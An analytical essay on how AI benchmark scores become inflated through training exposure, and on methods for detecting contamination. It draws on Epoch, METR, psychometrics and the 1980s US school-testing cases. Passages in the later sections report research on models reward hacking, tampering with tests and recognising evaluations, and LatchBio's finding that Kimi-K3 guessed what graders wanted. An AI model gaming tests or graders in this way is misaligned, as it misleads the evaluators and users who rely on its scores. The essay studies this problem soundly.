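If six of the ten have drifted, the same procedure makes the error worse. The average anchor is now 1.2 logits easier, so after alignment the four sound items look 1.2 logits harder and the six exposed ones only 0.8 easier. The analyst drops the sound items one by one and keeps six exposed anchors that agree perfectly, with the scale off by 2 logits. Using the median instead of the average fails in the same way. If all ten have become 2 logits easier, the answers are exactly what a 2-logit rise in ability would produce. Analysts can tell the two apart only with outside evidence, such as results from test-takers who couldn't have seen the items.

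Small samples also make drift hard to detect. When test-takers have an even chance on an item, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is 2/√n logits, which is 0.06 for 1,000 pupils and 0.45 for twenty models. The difference between two estimates, each from twenty models, has a standard error of 0.63, so a half-logit drift would be undetectable and a 2-logit drift would stand out only moderately.

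Running each model several times on the same task adds less information than one might hope. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied repeated runs of 26 AI models on METR's tasks. In 83 per cent of model-task pairs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

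The research organisation Epoch AI applies these methods to AI benchmarks. Its Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they were released years apart and have few tests in common. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks, which the index links through models tested on more than one of them, just as Flynn's studies linked tests through shared test-takers. The index treats each whole benchmark as a single item.

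Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Earlier, C stood for ability on fresh items, but here it is estimated from scores that may include exposure gains. Epoch estimates all three together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's adjusted scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. The slopes vary a lot. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, but only about 13 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

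Combining many benchmarks protects the index against exposure on a few of them. A hypothetical model with a capability of 145 should score 50 per cent on each of four benchmarks that have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. If exposure raises one score to 60 per cent, that benchmark alone implies a capability of about 149. The other three still imply 145, so the index rises by only about 1 point. With twenty such benchmarks, it would rise by about 0.2.

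It protects much less when exposure extends across many benchmarks or many models. If the model gains 10 points on all four benchmarks, its index rises by the full 4 points and its scores remain consistent with one another. If nearly every model has seen one benchmark, the fit will mostly estimate that benchmark to be easier than it is. An unexposed model then looks worse than it should, as in the earlier example where the group was more exposed than the model.

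Exposure can also affect scores through the way Epoch fixes its units. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5 is really 2 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the underlying scale, but exposure makes the gap look like 2.5. GPT-5 stays at 150, but each underlying unit is now worth 8 index points instead of 10, so an unexposed model 3 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 154 instead of 160. The published uncertainty ranges wouldn't reveal this, since they describe positions relative to the two fixed models.

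A common scale is also weaker when few results link its benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Having so few links also means that exposure on one of the linking benchmarks could shift a large part of the scale.

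These distortions matter most for claims about the speed of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, and people now use it that way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic and reports that the company's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. Exposure could produce part of such an acceleration, but only if it kept rising, because a constant gain from exposure raises the level of a trend without changing its slope.

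Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that there is no good interval scale for AI capability. Nobody has shown that each extra index point represents the same increase in capability, the way each extra degree on a thermometer represents the same increase in temperature. A claim that progress is "twice as fast" therefore depends partly on the formula used to compute the index.

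### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure meant to have meaning outside the test. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself typically works several times faster.

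METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. It usually runs a model six times on every task, then fits a curve for the probability of success, p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − β log₂ t

Here a reflects the model's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls each time task length doubles. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length t at which the right-hand side is zero. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, this is close to the Rasch formula, except that it uses human time in place of difficulty.

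METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so it can add new tasks without anchor items, but the choice of tasks still affects the results. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, though the models hadn't changed. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed most of the difference to the new set of tasks and to chance variation between runs, and thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties.

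The human times are also less certain than the curve suggests. In the enlarged set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better supported than the horizon lengths. The analysis couldn't test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could affect the trend too.

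Equal proportional increases in the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within that 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain from training exposure would also raise the horizon by an unusually large amount.

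Elsewhere on the scale the effect is smaller but still considerable. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.7 should complete 25 of fifty tasks if ten each take 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours. If practice on similar tasks lets it complete 30, and β stays fixed, the fitted horizon rises to about 98 minutes. In this simple version, the result depends only on how many tasks the model completes, not on which ones.

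When all models improve on one benchmark, Epoch's index counts part of the gain as a drop in that benchmark's estimated difficulty. The time-horizon measure has no such adjustment. A task that takes people two hours still counts as a two-hour task after every model has practised it, so the whole gain shows up as a longer horizon.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the original task set, warned that this could easily happen. It counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering, which developers were already working on. A developer could lift its horizon by training on more problems of those types, perhaps without meaning to. The post gave no evidence that anyone did so deliberately. It also suggested that the steady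 exponential trend might be a product of the fitted curve. In the comments, a METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend, and another commenter got a similar one with a different method. The concern about training is harder to dismiss. METR keeps some tasks private and uses services that don't retain them, which guards against copying, but developers can still train on similar problems.

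METR has since moved to harder tasks, partly because it considered readings above 16 hours unreliable on the January set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations of public models and concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Using METR's January estimate of a 131-day doubling time, the rise from 60 to 98 minutes in the invented example equals about three months of progress. A one-off gain of that size would hardly alter a multi-year trend, but it could easily change which of two rival models seems to be ahead.

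The new set also includes work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer to the required standard than those from a year earlier. Developers can use reinforcement learning much more easily where software can check the answer, so models have probably had more practice on the checkable tasks. That practice could explain some of the gap between the two kinds of work, but so could a real weakness in judgement. A time horizon fitted to the checkable tasks can't separate these explanations.

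## Foreseeing how measurement changes what is measured

METR and Epoch publish their results, so developers can see which abilities are tested and train for them. Anyone who publishes a baseline has to expect it to affect later scores. Social scientists have described three similar effects: people change their behaviour because of how others classify them, institutions work to improve the numbers that others judge them by, and published predictions alter the events they predict.

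### Looping effects

A classification can change the people it covers, and experts may then revise the classification to fit the changed people. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) calls this the looping effect.

His simplest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, and some psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. The first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the larger number to the symptoms they expected, and therapists began drawing out more personalities. They settled on childhood abuse as the cause, and patients then recovered memories of it. In an earlier passage that Tsou (2007) quotes, Hacking explained that people tend to behave as authority figures such as doctors expect.

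Autism is a harder case, because Hacking has no doubt that autistic children existed before psychiatrists introduced the diagnosis in 1943. Some of the children who received it grew into adults with fluent speech and only a few lasting difficulties. They changed experts' understanding of autism, and undiagnosed adults then recognised themselves in the new description. An early London survey found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, and later estimates were about ten times higher. Schools and doctors had become more alert to autism and the definition had widened, so researchers still argued over whether the condition itself had become more common. Similarly, a rising benchmark average leaves it unclear whether the underlying capability has improved.

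Hacking insists that a name alone does not change people. The loop also needs institutions, such as clinics and television talk shows for multiple personality, and experts with supposed knowledge to pass on.

In a 1999 book, Hacking separated interactive kinds, whose members respond to being classified, from indifferent kinds, such as quarks, whose members don't. Rachel Cooper argued in 2004 that he was wrong to treat kinds of people as fundamentally different from natural kinds. By 2007 he had given up the idea that interactive kinds form a distinct class, although he still thought the interactions were real. He replied to Cooper that nobody can define kinds of people or natural kinds clearly enough to say whether they differ.

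Muhammad Ali Khalidi argued in 2010 that interactive kinds also exist outside the human world. Dog breeding shows how this could work. Breeders judge dogs against a written standard and mate the ones that fit it, which changes the breed, and they sometimes rewrite the standard later. Selection is therefore enough to produce a loop, even if the things being selected are unaware of it.

Tsou (2025) objects that some classifications in the human sciences refer to biological kinds, which stay stable despite the feedback, so researchers can keep drawing reliable inferences about them. He also thinks that looping is a poor test for distinguishing the human sciences from the natural ones. If he is right, feedback alone doesn't show that a measure has become unreliable, and researchers have to find out how much the thing being measured has changed.

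### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with organisations rather than the people they classify. In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, he wrote that the more a quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This principle, now known as Campbell's law, applies to both the indicator and the work it measures.

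Campbell himself applied the law to schools. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process". One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' scores on a standardised test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test. In their defence, they pointed out that their agreed goal was to raise scores on that test.

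The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was discussing British monetary policy, where past relationships between interest rates and the money supply had broken down when officials tried to use them to steer the economy. The version most people quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

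Strathern's wording is more sweeping than Goodhart's. Goodhart wrote only that a relationship between two quantities tends to collapse under pressure. For a benchmark, the relevant relationship is that models with higher scores usually have more ability. A developer under pressure to raise scores can improve ability, which leaves the relationship intact, or add exposure gain, which weakens it. Goodhart's law doesn't predict the mix of the two, but speed is a reasonable guide, since a developer in a hurry will probably do whatever adds points fastest.

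Campbell's law also depends on people using the indicator to make decisions. Developers face far more pressure to score well on a benchmark that customers and investors follow than on one that a university group runs privately.

### Performative prediction

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a 1960s experiment, researchers told teachers that a test had identified certain pupils as about to improve rapidly. The researchers had picked these pupils at random, yet many of them improved more than their classmates. The study had many weaknesses, according to *Testing in American Schools*, a review by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, but it popularized the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

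Machine learning traditionally assumes that predictions don't affect the data. Juan Perdomo, Hardt and two colleagues dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people use the model. Changing θ therefore changes the data. The theory also covers people who deliberately change their behaviour to get a better prediction, as the Texarkana contractors did.

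Suppose a developer retrains after every round on whatever data the last model produced:

θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

The loss penalizes inaccurate predictions. A stable point is a value of θ that retraining leaves unchanged, because the model is already the best fit to the data that its own use generates.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the condition under which retraining is sure to reach a single stable point:

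ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The loss must be shaped like a bowl, and γ is the bowl's minimum curvature. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. The data must respond weakly enough, relative to the shape of the loss, that each correction is smaller than the last. If the loss has the wrong shape or the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle.

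A test norm can behave in the same way. Suppose schools aim at the published norm, and the publisher then computes a new one from their scores:

new norm = 30 + 0.6 × last norm

Starting from a norm of 50, the next values are 60, 66 and 69.6. Each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 75, where the norm settles because 30 + 0.6 × 75 = 75. In the theory's terms, the norm is a prediction of the average score. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.6, so the condition holds.

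The table shows what happens with other coefficients, always starting from 50 and ignoring any maximum score.

| Coefficient | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 66 | 69.6 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 110 | 140 | never |

When the coefficient is 1, each rise carries over in full to the next round and the norm rises by another 30 points. On a test with a maximum of 100, it reaches the ceiling in the second round. Above 1, each step is larger than the last. Even well below 1, small changes in the coefficient have large effects. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the settling point from 75 to 100.

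A norm can be badly inflated even after it has settled. If the pupils would have averaged 50 on new questions throughout, then 25 of the 75 points come from exposure to the test. Because this gain is constant, the norm is stable and predicts the next average perfectly, but it doesn't measure how well pupils do on questions they haven't prepared for.

*Performative Prediction* proves that, under certain conditions, every stable point lies near the optimum, meaning the parameters with the lowest loss once their effect on the data is included. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable points and the optimum can still be arbitrarily far apart. In one of its examples, retraining converges on the parameters with the highest loss.

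### How every US state came out above average

American primary schools had this problem in the 1980s, and the evidence is unusually good. *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) began with West Virginia, where third graders ranked at the 65th percentile on a commercial achievement test and sixth graders at the 62nd. Yet the state had the third-lowest college entrance scores in the country and the highest share of adults without a college education. Cannell asked which state could be below average if West Virginia was above it.

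Cannell was a physician and the president of Friends for Education, a small citizens' group. He wrote to the education departments of all 50 states, and every one eventually replied. Thirty-two tested primary pupils statewide, and all 32 scored above the publisher's national norm. In each of the other 18, the group telephoned the largest school districts, and most said their scores were above the national average. Of the 3,503 districts for which the group obtained results, 2,857 (82 per cent) were above the norm.

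Cannell thought the true figure was over 90 per cent, because the richer northern states were missing from most of the district data. He checked this in Michigan, which was close to the national average on most other indicators. Sixteen of its 20 largest districts were above the norm, and so were 19 of 20 others that he chose at random. The telephone answers are weak evidence, but the statewide results came from the states themselves.

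Rothman (1987) reported that the survey was believed to be the first of its kind. According to Education Week (1988), a report by the Southern Regional Education Board soon corroborated its findings. Friends for Education (1989) published a follow-up. People began calling the pattern the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

This is arithmetically possible because the publishers compared pupils with a sample that had taken the test years earlier, and usually drew a new sample only every eight to ten years. If pupils had learned more in the meantime, most could score above the old average, just as the Flynn effect raises IQ scores measured against old norms.

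That was the publishers' explanation, and they had some evidence for it. One publisher compared pupils who took its test in 1987 with a national sample from 1981 and found average gains of 8 to 13.3 points, depending on the grade (Education Week, 1988). Gains that large could have put most 1987 pupils above the 1981 average. But if the 1987 pupils had practised for the test, the gains would include the effects of coaching as well as any real rise in achievement.

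Cannell blamed the tests themselves. Schools reused the same questions for years, and he believed that teachers had worked them into their lessons. The samples used to set the norms had no special preparation and included more children in special education, whom schools often left out of later testing. Some of his better evidence is that several states scored well above the norm in the first year of a newly normed test, before the norms had time to age. Arkansas and Oklahoma, both weak on other indicators, were at the 60th percentile. This suggests that the norms were too easy from the start, but it is weak evidence of coaching, because teachers had hardly had time to learn the new questions.

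Cannell's evidence on coaching is mixed. In the three states that rotated questions or tested a different sample of schools each year, scores did not rise. Washington, D.C., replaced a 17-year-old test edition with a five-year-old one in 1986, and its scores fell by 20 percentile points. But West Virginia changed editions in 1984 without a significant drop, and Arkansas's scores rose when it changed tests. Cannell suspected that publishers had made the newer tests easier.

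A later study, *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms* (Linn, Graue and Sanders, 1990), checked the trends that states and districts reported against the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that schools had little reason to teach to. If the reported gains had come entirely from learning, the federal results should have risen at a similar rate. The reported scores rose faster, and the researchers concluded that part of the gain was spurious.

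American Educator (1999) quotes Linn's list of causes, which includes old norms, repeated use of one test form, the exclusion of weaker pupils and a narrow focus in teaching. National trends can't show how much each cause contributed. The drop in Washington, D.C., can't either, because the new edition brought new questions and harder norms at the same time.

### The district that changed tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, found a way to separate the two. They studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. Until 1986 the district used a commercial test they call Test C. It then switched to Test B, a similar multiple-choice test with norms seven years newer. Schools were under heavy pressure to do well on whichever test was in use.

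In 1990 the researchers picked classrooms at random and gave some of them Test C, which the district had not used for four years. In all, 840 pupils in 36 schools took it. The results are in grade equivalents, which give the school year and month in which a score is typical. The tests took place in spring, when the national median for third graders was 3.7, the seventh month of third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored as follows.

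| Test and year | Norms | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 | Older | 4.25 |
| Test B, 1987 | Newer | 3.7 |
| Test B, 1990 | Newer | 4.3 |
| Test C, 1990 | Older | 3.83 |
| Test C, 1990 | Newer | 3.7 |

The official results dipped when the new test arrived and then recovered. But pupils in 1990 scored about four months lower on Test C than pupils in 1986. Both groups took the same test and were scored against the same norms, so ageing norms can't explain any of the drop.

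The last row converts the 1990 Test C results to norms from within a year of Test B's, which lowers them by only a month or two. Even after this adjustment, pupils did about six months better on the test their schools were preparing them for. If newer norms would have lowered the 1986 scores by the same month or two, they explain perhaps a quarter of the 5.5-month fall in 1987. Most of the rest would come from unfamiliarity with the new test.

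The gap was much larger in some schools than in others. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile in mathematics on Test B but only the 51st on Test C.

Pupils' lack of effort on a test that didn't count probably wasn't the main problem. Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same type, and the scores came within a month, or two percentile points, of the official ones. A change in the district's population doesn't explain the results either, because the share of minority pupils in the schools had barely changed on average.

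If pupils had only memorised the answers to particular questions, they should have done worse on the new questions in the parallel form. They took that form a few weeks later, so extra practice could have hidden a loss. Still, it looks as though pupils had learned to do Test B's kind of question, and that this skill didn't carry over even to another multiple-choice mathematics test.

A third group took a test that the researchers wrote to cover the same content as Test B in a different format, which included open-ended questions. These questions might have been harder for anyone, so the researchers first calibrated the test in two other districts where schools weren't preparing for Test B. Pupils scored seven months and 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics, and three months and 7 points lower in reading.

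The reading results are generally less clear. Scores on Test C fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, as in mathematics, but the median school scored no higher on Test B than on Test C in 1990. Its Test B scores had never recovered from the switch. In vocabulary, the median school scored about two months higher on Test B.

The Office of Technology Assessment describes a related survey of teachers that helps explain these results. Seventy-nine per cent reported "great" or "substantial" pressure from district administrators and the media to raise scores. Half spent at least four weeks a year on worksheets and practice exercises for the test, and half gave less attention to subjects that it didn't cover. The researchers warned that the survey's findings might not hold elsewhere.

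Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that lax test security, rather than high stakes, inflated the scores. He complains that there is little evidence that high stakes were to blame, and that one of the main pieces is this experiment, which names neither the district nor the tests. That is a fair criticism, and one district can't show how common the problem was. But leaked questions are a poor explanation for this district's scores, since its pupils did just as well on a form with different questions.

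The parallel form is the most worrying part of the study for benchmarks, because someone who had checked Test B by writing new questions in the same style would have found nothing wrong.

### Which mechanisms apply to AI models

Campbell's law applies to AI with little change. Developers are in the same position as the schools, with customers and investors to impress. A model doesn't need to be aware of a benchmark for this to happen, because benchmark scores influence which training data developers choose, how they compare versions of the model, and which version they release.

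The norm formula may also explain why benchmark averages tend not to settle. Researchers usually justify a new method by beating the best earlier result, so the next target is the last record plus a margin, which means a coefficient of 1 in the formula. With such a target, scores keep climbing until they approach the maximum, whether the gains come from ability or exposure. Not every developer aims for the record on every benchmark, and those that do often fail to beat it. The effect should be strongest on the few benchmarks that developers feature in their announcements.

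Looping in Hacking's original sense applies less directly to AI models. A model doesn't read its own score, and publishing the score doesn't change its parameters. But later models train on papers about earlier ones, along with test results, news stories and fiction about AI, so a description of how AI systems behave can reach their successors.

Recent experiments show that such descriptions can change behaviour. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published by Anthropic researchers in January 2025, describes experiments with two sets of artificial documents. One set claimed that Anthropic's Claude models often reward hack, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, and the other claimed that they never do. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, showed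 more deceptive reasoning and occasionally tried to tamper with the tests in coding tasks. Those trained on the second set showed no change or behaved slightly better. The kind of further training developers use before release removed the most severe behaviour.

Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea in pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent on the researchers' test. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

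Both experiments used high concentrations of artificial documents, so they show that the mechanism works but not how strong it is in ordinary web text. They also concern behaviour rather than capability. A model can imitate a description of bad behaviour, but reading that AI systems score 90 per cent in mathematics won't teach it any mathematics. Published test questions and solutions therefore matter much more for capability baselines than published scores do. Norms for behaviour, such as how often models deceive users, could be more exposed to looping.

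Performative prediction describes the whole cycle. Developers release models, people write about them and with them, and the next models train on the result, so the data depend partly on earlier models' parameters. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that this cycle will settle, because it requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have, and because nobody has a good estimate of how strongly the data respond to changes in the models.

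Models can also react to a test while taking it, if they recognise that it is a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 study, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not yet as well as people.

A more recent example is *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, published in July 2026 by LatchBio, a biology software company. It analysed 2,544 runs of the open model Kimi-K3 on the company's own benchmarks. In about 61 per cent of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader or a reference answer, or speculated about how the test was built. The figure was 28 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 10 to 14 per cent for three versions of GPT-5.6 and zero for Grok 4.5. On one benchmark, Kimi-K3 still referred to evaluation in 29 per cent of runs after LatchBio removed every mention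 of it from the task.

These figures come from keyword searches, so they depend on what each model writes down. LatchBio itself suspects that other models recognise tests just as well but write it down less often. A search can also match unrelated phrases, such as a model's description of a statistical test. The differences between models are therefore weak evidence about which is most aware of being tested.

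Recognising a test also does not necessarily raise the score. On LatchBio's benchmarks, runs that mentioned the evaluation tended to score lower than runs that didn't, and they produced about four times as much output. This could be partly because models speculate more about the grader when a task is hard. In some runs, Kimi-K3 guessed which answer the test's author wanted, then tried different methods until one produced it. If the guess is right, a grader that checks only the final answer would give that run full marks.

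## Checking whether a benchmark was in the training data

In some of LatchBio's runs, Kimi-K3 tried to guess the grader's rules, which a model trained on those rules wouldn't need to do. How evaluators can check whether a model was trained on a test depends on whether they have access to the training text, the probabilities the model assigns to words, or only the text it writes.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that people who call a benchmark contaminated often confuse whether solutions were available for training with whether an agent could reach them during the test. The two questions need different evidence. The paper examines nine benchmark setups on a public ranking of AI agents, along with the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It finds that contamination was possible in many places but confirms fewer actual incidents.

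### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training text for the benchmark's questions. Developers usually split each question into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and search for each run. OpenAI used runs of up to 13 words when it checked GPT-3 in 2020.

A 30-word question contains 18 runs of 13 words, so an exact copy gives 18 matches. Changing only the 10th and 20th words removes all 18, because no unchanged stretch is then longer than ten words. Runs of 8 words would still give 7 matches out of 23, but short runs also match stock phrases such as "which of the following statements is most likely". Chai and colleagues found that leaked questions raised scores just as much when they matched the test only in meaning, so word matching can miss leaks that raise scores as much as exact copies do.

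Some benchmark authors add a long random string, known as a canary, to each of their files and ask developers to discard any document that contains it. Searching for the string is quick, and a hit is nearly always a copy of the benchmark or a page about it. Evaluators who don't have the training text can ask a model to complete the string, which it couldn't do by guessing. But if someone pastes the questions into a blog post without the canary, neither check will detect that copy.

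To find reworded test questions, researchers use a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They retrieve the passages closest to each test question, and a person or a language model judges whether any of them is the same question. The judge has to decide how different a question must be to count as new. For example, one problem might ask for the speed of a train that covers 60 km in 45 minutes, and another for the speed of a bus that covers 90 km in two hours. The method is the same but the answers differ, so whether the second counts as a leak of the first or as ordinary practice depends on how strict the judge is.

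### The reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

Outsiders can run these searches only if the developer publishes the training data. The Soofi S team did, which is how outsiders found the reworded GPQA questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) covered the release on 13 July and added news of the leak on 24 July. In the original results, Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same internal design.

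The questions were in QA-base, the team's dataset of paraphrased practice questions. It contained 1.43 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in English and 1.87 billion in German, about 0.05 per cent of the text the team had assembled for that phase of training. Droste and colleagues then checked all of QA-base and found that the same labelling mistake had let in three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, a grammar test called BLiMP, and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They hadn't reported scores on these, but disclosed the contamination so that nobody would mistake other people's results on them for ability.

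The GPQA-Diamond score had risen steadily, with no sign of contamination that the team could see. Droste and colleagues think that paraphrased questions making up a tiny fraction of the data will inflate the score slowly, in a way that looks exactly like learning. They add that they never regarded tracking scores during training as a defence against contamination.

They now check each benchmark's original publication to see which part is for training, instead of trusting the label, and they screen the final training data for n-grams that overlap with their tests. The label check fixes the cause, but the n-gram screening would probably have missed most of these questions because they were reworded.

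Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, who worked on the project, sees the discovery as evidence that openness works, according to The Decoder. Outsiders could not have searched a closed dataset, which supports his view. The questions were also much easier to find because they were in a small, separately published dataset that the team itself described as benchmark material, rather than scattered through trillions of tokens of web text.

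### Unusually low loss

An evaluator without the training text may still be able to measure how predictable a model finds a test. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a text of N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given the tokens before it)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss on a test suggests that the model was trained on it. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave each actual token a probability of 50 per cent, and 0.11 if it gave each one 90 per cent.

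It is hard to decide what counts as an unusually low loss. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that low loss doesn't have to mean memorisation. Simple or formulaic text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Evaluators can compare the test with newly written questions of the same kind, but they then face the problem of choosing a comparison group again. If the new questions have less predictable wording, their loss will be higher even if the model never saw the test.

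In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested several methods of this kind on models with public training data. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. Large models often see a document only about once during training, which leaves little trace. Some earlier successes had come from comparing older texts in the training data with newer texts outside it, so the methods may have been detecting a text's date rather than whether the model had trained on it.

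### Whether the model prefers the published order

In 2023 Yonatan Oren and colleagues avoided the comparison problem by comparing different orderings of the same benchmark. Many benchmark files list their items in an arbitrary order. A model that was not trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that was trained on it may have learned which question follows which.

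The evaluator first computes the probability that the model gives to the items in their published order. The evaluator then shuffles them many times and computes the probability of each shuffled version. Every version contains the same questions, so easy wording can't explain a preference for one of them. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model has never seen the file, is

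p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as likely as the published one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If a model has not seen the benchmark, the published order will rank above all 99 shuffles by chance once in 100 times. An evaluator who reports contamination only when that happens will wrongly flag 1 per cent of unexposed models, however well they predict text.

Anyone who runs the test many times needs a stricter limit. At a limit of 5 per cent, checking four unexposed models on 20 benchmarks would produce four false alarms on average. Dividing the limit by the number of checks, 80, keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent, but each check then needs at least 1,599 shuffles. To reduce computation, Oren and colleagues also split a benchmark into sections, compared the published order with shuffled ones inside each section, and ran a standard significance test on the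 differences. Their method could detect a test set of 1,000 items that appeared only a few times in a fairly small model's training data. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in the popular public models they tested.

The test's limit on false alarms holds only if the published order is arbitrary. When a file groups questions by topic, or lists several questions about one passage together, each question helps predict the next, so even a model that never saw the benchmark will prefer the published order. The test can also miss real leaks, because the model had no order to learn if the questions came from scattered web pages or the developer shuffled them before training. The Soofi team shuffled and mixed its data, so this test would probably have missed the GPQA leak as well.

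### Completing questions from memory

An evaluator of many commercial models can see only the text that the model writes, so the evaluator has to find text the model could write only if it had been trained on the test.

One approach is to give the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. An exact match suggests that the question was in the training data, but the second half can often be guessed from the first. A stronger test hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer, but is much less help in guessing which wrong answers the question's author chose. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites work by Deng and colleagues in which some commercial models could supply the missing option. Evaluators still have to leave out predictable options,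 such as 40 when the others are 10, 20 and 30.

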